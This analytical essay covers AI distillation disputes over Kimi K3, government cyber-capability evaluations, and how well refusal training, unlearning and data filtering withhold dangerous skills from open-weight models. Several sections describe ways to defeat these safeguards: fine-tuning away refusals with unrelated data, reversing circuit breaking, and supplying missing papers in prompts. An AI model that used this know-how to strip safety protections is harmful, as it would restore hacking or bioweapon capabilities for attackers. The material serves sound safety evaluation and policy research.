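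Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs, as Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Other researchers also objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. It had published one such change, and in its experiments a model with that change matched a standard model's performance with 20% less training computation. But a company can improve its architecture and distil a rival's model at the same time.

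The dates are a more serious problem for Kratsios. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June and returned on 1 July. K3 appeared 15 days later. The Japanese news report *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (ASCII.jp, 2026) noted doubts that anyone could distil a model on a large scale so quickly. NDTV quoted an anonymous commentator who claimed, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May.

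Moonshot could have collected the data in 15 days. Its 23 million exchanges between May and July average about 250,000 a day, a rate that would have yielded nearly four million in that time, more than Anthropic attributed to it in the entire February report. MiniMax had already shown that a laboratory can redirect a campaign to a new model within a day. Moonshot would still have had to clean the data, train on it and test the result before launch, and it could not have repeated K3's pretraining in that time. So Fable might have contributed some late improvements to K3, but hardly its basic abilities.

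The evidence that Moonshot learned from older Claude models is much better. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting Claude's reasoning for training, and the model it identifies is nearly always Opus. K3 has also introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3, asked to continue a reply someone else had begun, produced the dated identifiers of specific Claude versions, including one from November 2025 for Opus 4.5.

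K3's confusion about its name is weak evidence on its own, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek in Chinese. The identifiers are more specific. Real Claude models never include them in descriptions of themselves, so K3's training data must have included them in some other text, perhaps records of requests to Claude or public code that calls it. They point to Opus and do not show that Moonshot used Fable.

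Soon after Kimi K3 launched, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six, with its post-training closer to the frontier than its pretraining. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could the developer being better at post-training.

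### What K3 could and couldn't do

Kratsios' accusation matters for partial release because Anthropic withholds some of Fable's abilities from the public. If Moonshot copied Fable's public answers and K3 turned out poor at hacking, Anthropic could argue that it had given access to most of a model's abilities without giving away the dangerous ones. The day after the accusation, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

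The institutes used two tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in attacking each of 41 real flaws discovered after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. An early stage is crashing the program, and later ones include reading and changing memory that should be off limits and redirecting what the program does. The last and most dangerous stage is a full exploit, called arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

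The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, which the institutes think would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulation has a deliberate route to the end but no defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alarm have no consequences. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

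| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the strongest two |

The difference in full exploits is too large to be luck. A model that produced a full exploit in one of every 14 tries would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 41 tasks, and the best US models succeeded about half the time. The figures for complete attacks are less certain because ten attempts is a small sample.

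The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking networks during the tests. The best US models were more capable, but the institutes tested them without the safeguards that apply to the public. In late July, someone without approved access who wanted to attack a network might well have got more help from K3 than from Fable 5.

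### Why K3 was weaker at hacking

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks, K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. It would then do well on general benchmarks and badly at exploits. The article took the institutes' results as support for this, since turning off the safeguards had revealed skills that distillers could hardly reach through public services.

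This explanation fits K3's uneven scores and Z.ai's failure with Fable. GLM-5.2, another suspected product of distillation, had similar results, doing well at discovering flaws but producing no full exploits. But running the US models without safeguards showed only that they could write exploits, not why K3 couldn't.

K3 may instead have learned from a model that was bad at writing exploits. Opus 4.8 did far worse than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's Firefox test. If most of Moonshot's data came from Opus, as Anthropic's report suggests, K3 would have been poor at writing exploits even without a classifier. Withholding would still have helped in that case, by limiting Moonshot's time with Anthropic's strongest model. That protection ends once the model has been on sale for long enough.

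K3 may also just have been a few months behind, like other open models. GPT-5.5 had reached 34% in Anthropic's earlier test on the same part of Chrome. If that test was comparable with ExploitBench, K3's 32% was an ordinary score for a slightly older frontier model. A small lag could well show most in exploit development, because one mistake in a long chain of steps leaves the model with no exploit. The three-point gap on a general index and the 44-point gap on ExploitBench measure different things, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

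The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a selection of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, whereas they had tested the other models on more tasks in more areas. K3's result in The Last Ones is consistent with that estimate, but two tests are not enough to tell whether K3 lacked a particular blocked skill or was weaker at hacking in general.

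K3's hacking ability also depended on Moonshot's choices. A developer can write its own hacking tasks and train a model on them, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of this training K3 received. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored much higher on a hacking test, so the company soon overcame whatever had limited K3.

The teacher and the ordinary lag seem more likely than Fable's classifiers to explain most of the gap, because the classifiers could have mattered only if Moonshot had used Fable heavily, and the dates make that doubtful. Z.ai's case remains better evidence that such classifiers work.

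### What evidence would settle it

Dated records could establish whether Moonshot used Fable. Anthropic has logs of the accounts it linked to Moonshot, and could show an independent examiner how many of their requests went to Fable 5 before 16 July. Moonshot could produce its training records, or versions of K3 it had saved in June. If a June version scored as well as the published model, Fable could have contributed very little. Kratsios could also release the information he referred to, unless doing so would expose how the government got it.

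A developer can also prepare evidence of copying by training a hidden mark into a model and then looking for it in suspected copies. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes a mark based on the structure of a model's sentences. The paper tests whether the mark survives distillation by training student models on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, with 0% to 40% of them about mathematics, which it treats as the target subject. The distiller sees only the answers and does not know about the mark. Such a mark could identify the copied model much more reliably than a student's claim to be Claude, but the developer would have to add it before anyone collected the answers.

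None of this would show whether blocking a subject keeps the skill from passing to the student, which matters more for partial release than who copied whom. Testing that requires a controlled experiment with three copies of the same student. Researchers would train one on a teacher's answers with its classifiers on, train another on the same teacher's answers with the classifiers off, and give the third no further training. They would then test all three on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. If the first copy did no better than the third, the block would have worked. If it did nearly as well as the second, Anthropic's warning that general reasoning carries dangerous skills with it would be right. Anthropic is unusually well placed to run this experiment because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different restrictions.

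Testing K3 on biology would be quicker. Fable 5 blocks most requests about biology and chemistry as well as hacking, so if K3 was trained on Fable's answers, it should trail the best US models in biology and chemistry too. If K3 kept up in biology and fell behind only in writing exploits, Fable's classifiers would be a poor explanation for that weakness.

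## Whether a dangerous skill can be left out of downloadable weights

Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, where customers cannot switch them off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can withhold a skill only by leaving it out of the weights or making it too hard to recover. The usual measure of success is tamper resistance, the effort someone with the weights needs to restore a removed or blocked skill.

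### Hiding a skill, erasing it or never teaching it

The easiest approach is refusal training. Developers show a finished model examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and adjust its weights until it declines such requests. The model keeps what it learned from dangerous material during pretraining, because refusal training only rewards it for declining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them.

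Refusals are easy to undo because an attacker only has to change the model's habit of refusing, and doesn't have to know anything about the subject. Suppose a model knows how locks work but refuses to explain how to pick one. An attacker can fine-tune it on examples of a model answering whatever people ask, and none of the examples need to mention locks.

Removal after training, often called unlearning, tries to erase the knowledge itself. One of the stronger methods is circuit breaking, which changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads text. Developers fine-tune the model on two collections of text. On harmless text, the training penalises any change in the activations. On dangerous text, it pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers receive something close to noise. Developers can add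 latent adversarial training, in which they deliberately disturb the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then train the model to suppress it despite the disturbance.

This kind of removal only modestly adjusts a model that learned the subject thoroughly, and another modest adjustment can usually reverse it. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. A step is one small correction to the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

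Data filtering acts earlier, by keeping the subject out of the training text. An attacker then has to find the missing material and train the model on enough of it to teach it the subject, which should take far more work than restoring knowledge already in its weights.

| Approach | What the developer does | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the finished model to decline certain requests | Train away the habit of declining |
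| Removal after training | Alters the finished model so that it handles the subject badly | Reverse the alteration, sometimes with unrelated text |
| Data filtering | Takes the subject out of the training text | Collect the missing material and teach it, or supply it with each question |

### Training models without the subject

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the filtering, so any difference in their knowledge could be attributed to the missing text.

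The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two keywords from a list that another model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. The milder version, used for the last part of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, and discarded about 5% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, so the added computing is not a serious objection to it.

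Measuring what the models knew was harder. The researchers used a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not measurably decline.

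Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering until the researchers tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on threat-related documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as the methods applied after training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change. A firm with no bad intentions could therefore restore a skill that circuit breaking had suppressed, without noticing.

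This is the best evidence that a developer can leave something out of public weights, but the attack was small by the standards of a government. It used two Nvidia H200 chips for about 17 hours, which would probably cost no more than a couple of hundred dollars to rent. The attackers' text was about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. If the discarded documents were of average length, the filter removed something like 40 billion tokens, more than a hundred times what the attackers put back. Much of that was presumably harmless biology, so an attacker would not need to replace it all. Even so, holding up for 10,000 steps does not show that the filter would stop an army.

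It might also be easier to teach the missing facts to a filtered frontier model, because larger models tend to learn new facts from fewer examples, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models. The unfiltered baseline answered only about half of the original test correctly. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the test measures only factual knowledge, and making a weapon would take other abilities too.

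The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology, reasoning that this might protect them better than teaching them none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related documents with errors and mixed these into the later part of training. The attempt failed because the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that reading biology-like text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

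### When the recipient supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked filtered models to answer them with and without the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract. A recipient who has the relevant papers, or who connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get round the filter without training the model further.

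Circuit breaking did better here. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when they were given the answer, because the method interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as with its recall. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts, every defence they tested failed.

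How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about a single fact in an abstract, but it is weaker for a long project, where much of a capable model's help comes from connecting dozens of documents and noticing what went wrong. It is also not very reassuring when the user is a state, which has libraries, specialists and possibly classified material of its own. Filtering seems best suited to stopping a person who doesn't know what to look for.

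The same limit can be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter the subject out of a closed model and keep the removed material in a database that only vetted users' sessions can search. This would make trusted access less dependent on classifiers, because someone who bypassed the public version's refusals would still learn little about the subject.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

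Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They let the biology version browse the web, and trained the hacking version on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The test assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and bring their own material, and *Deep Ignorance* supports both assumptions.

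*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports the results for biology. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which practitioners seldom write down, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available to the public, but judged the addition small enough to go ahead.

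OpenAI thus treated tampering as certain and judged the release by its marginal risk. Its test was a weak basis for that judgement. The best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of the human expert score, and models with such similar scores near the top are hard to tell apart. The 1.2-point gap between gpt-oss and the closed model may mean that gpt-oss was nearly as useful, or that the test could no longer measure the difference.

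The study's method was sounder than its test. An outsider would struggle to match OpenAI's engineers and computing power at fine-tuning its own model, so the study gives a rough upper limit on what most attackers could achieve, at least with the techniques of 2025. Few developers have published similar studies of later, much stronger open-weight models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot became the first developer of a near-frontier open-weight model to publish figures on what was lost by leaving a skill out. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. The figures suggest that leaving out the obvious material does not reduce a model's hacking ability very much.

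Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, much of it reinforcement learning carried out jointly across hundreds of subject areas. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into its mid-training text (selected, higher-quality documents used after pretraining) and its reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises). Moonshot removed the material from both and kept ordinary programming.

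Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures, so their effect can be measured. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released version 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3, the previous model, had scored 33%. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.5 points over K3, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

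Even that sixth is uncertain. A table of Moonshot's results in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the same test and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All five scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or some small multiple of that. If it has 21, the unfiltered version solved 19, the released version 17 and K3 seven. The jump from K3's seven to the released version's 17 is much too large to be luck. But if chance decided each task separately, two equally skilled models that each solved 18 on average would differ by two or more about half the time. The filter may well have had a real effect, since removing practice material ought to reduce skill, but this test can hardly show how large that effect was.

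Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro on two hacking tests that other organisations designed. The US models in the table fell back on another model when safeguards stopped them, so their scores may understate what they can do without safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 74.7% | 20.7% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15.0% | 57.1% |
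| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 30.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 34.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | Not given |

In the British and American tests of July, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the best US models on ExploitBench. Three months later, Moonshot's filtered model nearly matched those US models' scores, if the two sets of tests are comparable. The outside evidence is similar. Colville reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests. Colville also reports that, unlike some other Chinese models, K3.1 Pro refused none of the questions on safety grounds, so a user who downloads the weights doesn't have to remove any refusals.

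The comparison between the two versions shows how filtering affected a model that nobody had tampered with. Moonshot has published no result for the released version after fine-tuning on the missing material. The filter was also applied late, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the main training text and the later, more selective stage, so their strong results are evidence for filtering at both stages, but not for filtering that begins after a model has been trained on much of the internet.

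Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it did not, since Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Astra all scored higher. But under this rule, the permitted level of skill rises whenever a competitor's closed model improves. According to Colville, Moonshot also argued, as Z.ai had in August, that open weights would help defenders.

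Moonshot may have had a legal reason too. In mid-October, the week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws. A company that lets anyone in the world download its model has an interest in being able to show that it removed such material. The draft is still open for comment, and nobody has said how it would apply to a general model that is good at finding flaws.

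K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than any home computer's graphics card can hold, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running a model does. Most amateurs would therefore have to wait for somebody else to alter the model and host it online, but the memory requirement would not delay an army's cyber unit for long.

### Why programming and hacking overlap

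A program might store a customer's name in a space meant for 64 letters without checking the name's length, so a longer name spills over into neighbouring memory. To repair this, a programmer has to read the code, notice the missing check, enter a long name to confirm that the program crashes, add the check, and try the long name again. An attacker also reads the code, notices the missing check and makes the program crash, but then chooses the overflowing text so that the program does something its owner did not intend.

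A coding model has to learn the shared steps, because finding the cause of a crash is a large part of ordinary programming. A filter can remove material specific to attacks, such as published exploits and write-ups of hacking contests. But exploitation also relies on keeping track of memory, planning a long chain of actions and trying again after a failure, all of which a model practises when it debugs harmless software. According to Colville, Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had broadly raised its model's hacking ability. Anthropic said much the same about Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning the older model.

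Training in programming does not automatically improve hacking skill, however. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares how related models perform in interactive hacking contests before and after training focused on programming. The effect ranged from a substantial decline to a clear improvement, depending on whether the training examples taught the reasoning that security work requires. Filtering might therefore work by removing examples that teach this reasoning. The finding also makes Moonshot's explanation of its own result a little less certain, because reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas may have included security reasoning under other names, which a filter looking for hacking would miss.

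*MiST* (2026) helps explain why it matters when in training a model is given security material. It compared an 8-billion-parameter model given extra security text in mid-training with the ordinary version. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning on tasks such as sorting known software flaws into categories and rating their severity. The model with the extra text was more accurate throughout and needed less change during that training. Presumably, a model without such text would need to change more when someone tries to train it for security work, which would fit the drop Moonshot reported. But the tasks in *MiST* are defensive and very different from breaking into systems, and an attacker could add the text back.

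According to Colville, filtering slows the growth of hacking skill but does not stop it if general coding ability keeps improving. The evidence supports this, though "slows" may be too strong a word for K3.1 Pro, which scored 48 points higher than its unfiltered predecessor.

A filter can also lose its value because of other developers. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored above K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Someone who wants the abilities that K3.1 Pro lost because of Moonshot's filter might choose a different model.

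### Which skills a developer could leave out

Filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking, because much of what is dangerous in biology consists of specific experimental findings. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone how a particular virus behaves in an animal, so a model trained without the published result probably won't predict it. The relevant papers are also a small share of all text, and a keyword list can find most of them. In hacking, a model can derive much of what a filter removes.

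The two subjects also differ in how easily an attacker can restore the missing skill. A computer can check at once whether an attempted break-in worked, so an attacker who holds the weights can have the model practise against software and reward it for each success. OpenAI trained its hacking version of gpt-oss on practice systems like this. Most laboratory work can't be checked this quickly, because testing an answer means doing an experiment over days or weeks.

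Dangerous biology is only relatively narrow, and it is hard to separate from the rest of the subject. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in twelve, most of which must have been unrelated to weapons, and Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 stop most biology requests for the same reason. A medical researcher might find a filtered model noticeably worse at virology. Moonshot, the most prominent open-weight developer to try filtering, announced curbs on hacking for K3.1 Pro rather than on biology, the subject best suited to filtering. The model scored 80.6% on BioMysteryBench, a biology test, within about a point of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

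Filtering looks plausible where the harm depends on particular facts that a capable model can't deduce, honest users rarely need those facts, and an attacker has no easy way to recreate them. Some knowledge about biological and chemical weapons fits this description, but hacking fits it badly. So do most things an armed force would want from a general model, such as translating intercepted messages, summarising reports, planning supplies and writing software, because everyone else wants these skills too. A developer cannot leave them out of a useful model and would have to restrict access to it instead.

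### A test that could show it

A developer that says it has left a skill out should be able to show how much money and expertise it would take to restore it. Testers would start with two models that differ only in the filtering, as in *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's comparison. They would fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material with increasing budgets and record what it took to match the unfiltered model. They would repeat the test with the relevant documents available to the model during use, since this is where filtering failed. A filter that could be undone for a few hundred dollars would protect against very little, while one that took millions of dollars or a team of specialists to undo would stop most criminals and many small states.

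That result means little unless the testers say what kind of attacker they are imitating. Zhang proposes that they specify the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the test begins. A model that is safe against a lone graduate student with a month and a rented server could be unsafe against a military laboratory with a year. Zhang thinks this matters most for open weights because a developer that misjudges its attackers cannot take the model back.

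The earlier experiments also show that a reliable test needs questions a model can't guess from the options, enough difficulty to keep the best models well short of full marks, and enough tasks for a ten-point difference to be meaningful. Testers would also have to check the skills that the developer meant to keep. For hacking, they would test whether the filtered model can still find and repair flaws as well as its unfiltered twin, because defenders would be worse off if it couldn't.

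Moonshot already has both versions of K3.1 Pro, so it could run such a test now, preferably with an outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute doing the tampering. The testers would have to guard the restored model as carefully as a closed one and publish only the totals. Developers should run the test before publishing the weights. Moonshot put the model on its own service in October and released the weights in early November, which left less than two weeks to act on a bad result.

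## What published methods and know-how let others rebuild

A developer that guards its weights may still publish much about how it made them. Papers earn it credit and attract researchers, and a safety technique does more good if competitors adopt it. Whether a company can publish this and still keep others from rebuilding the system depends on how much of the skill needed to build it can be written down. Scholars of nuclear weapons were debating this question long before AI companies faced it.

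### What the bomb designers could not write down

On one view, a capable rival can rebuild a technology with little more than a description of it and the knowledge that it works. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, recounts how unsure the Americans were that an atomic bomb could be built. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort only after a third scientific committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. As late as 1945 the designers did not know whether they could set off plutonium by squeezing it with explosives. The Trinity test in July 1945 showed them, and every later programme, that this worked.

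The opposing view is that much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully put it into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if the existing designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them rather than copy them. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare this knowledge to riding a bicycle, which children aren't taught with a list of instructions.

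MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long copying took. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer to copy the bomb, even with help from scientists who had worked on the original. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even simulation programs of up to a million lines did not replace human judgement, and the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

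These histories do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge well. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis describes two cases that come closer. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all the documents of the first, Los Alamos, and its first two tests still failed, though partly because its designers were trying new materials and techniques. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but they hardly speeded up its programme. The Pakistani case is close to a direct test of how much documents help, but it rests on news reports.

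Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but draws a weaker conclusion from it. A programme that lacks it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. He adds that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by PCR, and now they buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly. If Dennis is right, a developer that publishes its methods but keeps its staff and code should expect to delay its rivals but not stop them.

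### Two students and GPT-2

In 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling used OpenAI's technical paper to rebuild GPT-2 at full size, while the company was still withholding the full weights, dataset and training code. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated.

The students who rebuilt GPT-2 started from the published code of Grover, a similar text generator, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of its settings. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the pages, because the GPT-2 paper gave few details and OpenAI did not answer their questions. A sample that OpenAI published later showed that one guess was wrong: they had dropped every document shorter than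 128 tokens, while OpenAI had kept some as short as 40. The error made little difference, since their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they tried.

This result fits the view that a published description is nearly enough to rebuild a model, although the students also had free computing and two senior co-authors. The students thought an overwhelming number of people could do the same. OpenAI's contact with more than five groups of replicators by August suggests they were roughly right.

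Tacit skill did play some part. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt in 2019, describes problems with Google's AI chips that no manual covered and that the writer solved by trial and error. But anyone could practise on those chips, and the skill had little to do with GPT-2. Trial and error also takes far fewer resources in software than in weapons design, because a failed training run uses up computing time, while a failed nuclear test uses up a bomb.

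### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold is a series of models from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the weights of AlphaFold 2 but not its training code. It released less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules such as DNA and drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a programmer can follow, but without working code or weights.

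Other scientists had to use the model through a website, which at first limited them to ten predictions a day, later twenty, accepted only a fixed list of small molecules and forbade commercial use, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature*'s editor mentioned biosecurity as one thing the journal considers in decisions about such restrictions, but a senior author on the paper reportedly said that the benefits far outweighed any added biological risk. Commercial interest looks like the more important reason, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted to use the model for drug discovery through a subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs.

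The restrictions quickly led to competing models. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that companies including ByteDance and Chai Discovery built models from the training details in the paper. Chai released its version in September 2024, four months after the paper. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, which MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* called an equivalent.

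OpenFold, an academic project at Columbia University and elsewhere, took until October 2025 to release a preview of its version of AlphaFold 3. It wanted to publish everything, including the training data. DeepMind had enlarged its training set with tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions, and OpenFold had to compute its own. Its staff estimated that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, some $15 million of it on the dataset. OpenFold could generate this data because DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's weights, which let anyone run the model. A developer deciding what to withhold should therefore consider what others can produce with its earlier releases.

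Tacit knowledge mattered more for rebuilding AlphaFold 3 than for GPT-2. OpenFold co-founder Mohammed AlQuraishi said his team had largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 with its first training run. AlphaFold 3 was more "finicky", because a change that improved predictions for one kind of molecule could make them worse for another. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, a vendor's account, says that many models that supposedly matched AlphaFold 3 did worse in independent tests. By mid-2026 the company had found three that clearly beat it. Others therefore needed four to six months to build a useful model, and perhaps two years to build one that was reliably better.

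Many people wanted an open version of AlphaFold 3 for legitimate reasons, which probably led to one sooner. Thirty-seven drug companies now share the cost of OpenFold, partly to avoid depending on Google. A capability that only criminals or armies want would not attract that kind of support, though an army could fund its own development.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but did not publish the training details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way, and published a paper describing its training.

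Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) credits the R1 paper with revealing the central idea, which is to apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programming tasks. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. With enough practice, it starts to check its own work and backtrack when an approach fails.

DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained model in V3, so it lacked only the later stage of training that OpenAI had used for o1. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on the pretraining loss of GPT-4o and o1. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and it was almost the same for both models, about 0.904. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Nearly all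 of o1's advantage must therefore have come after pretraining.

It is harder to judge how much the announcement itself helped. According to Pathways AI, researchers had tried for years to make something similar work, and they learned from o1 that it could. If that was the decisive information, OpenAI revealed it on the first day, however little it published afterwards. But four months is a short time to start and finish such a project, so DeepSeek may already have been far along, and distilling other companies' models may also have helped. DeepSeek's records of when the work began would be better evidence than any comparison of release dates.

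OpenAI's secrecy stopped mattering much once DeepSeek published its methods. A method stays secret only while everyone who finds it keeps quiet, and a company that is behind has good reasons to publish, because publishing attracts users and researchers. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in July 2026, releasing a technical report, software for running the model efficiently and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. American companies can use these too.

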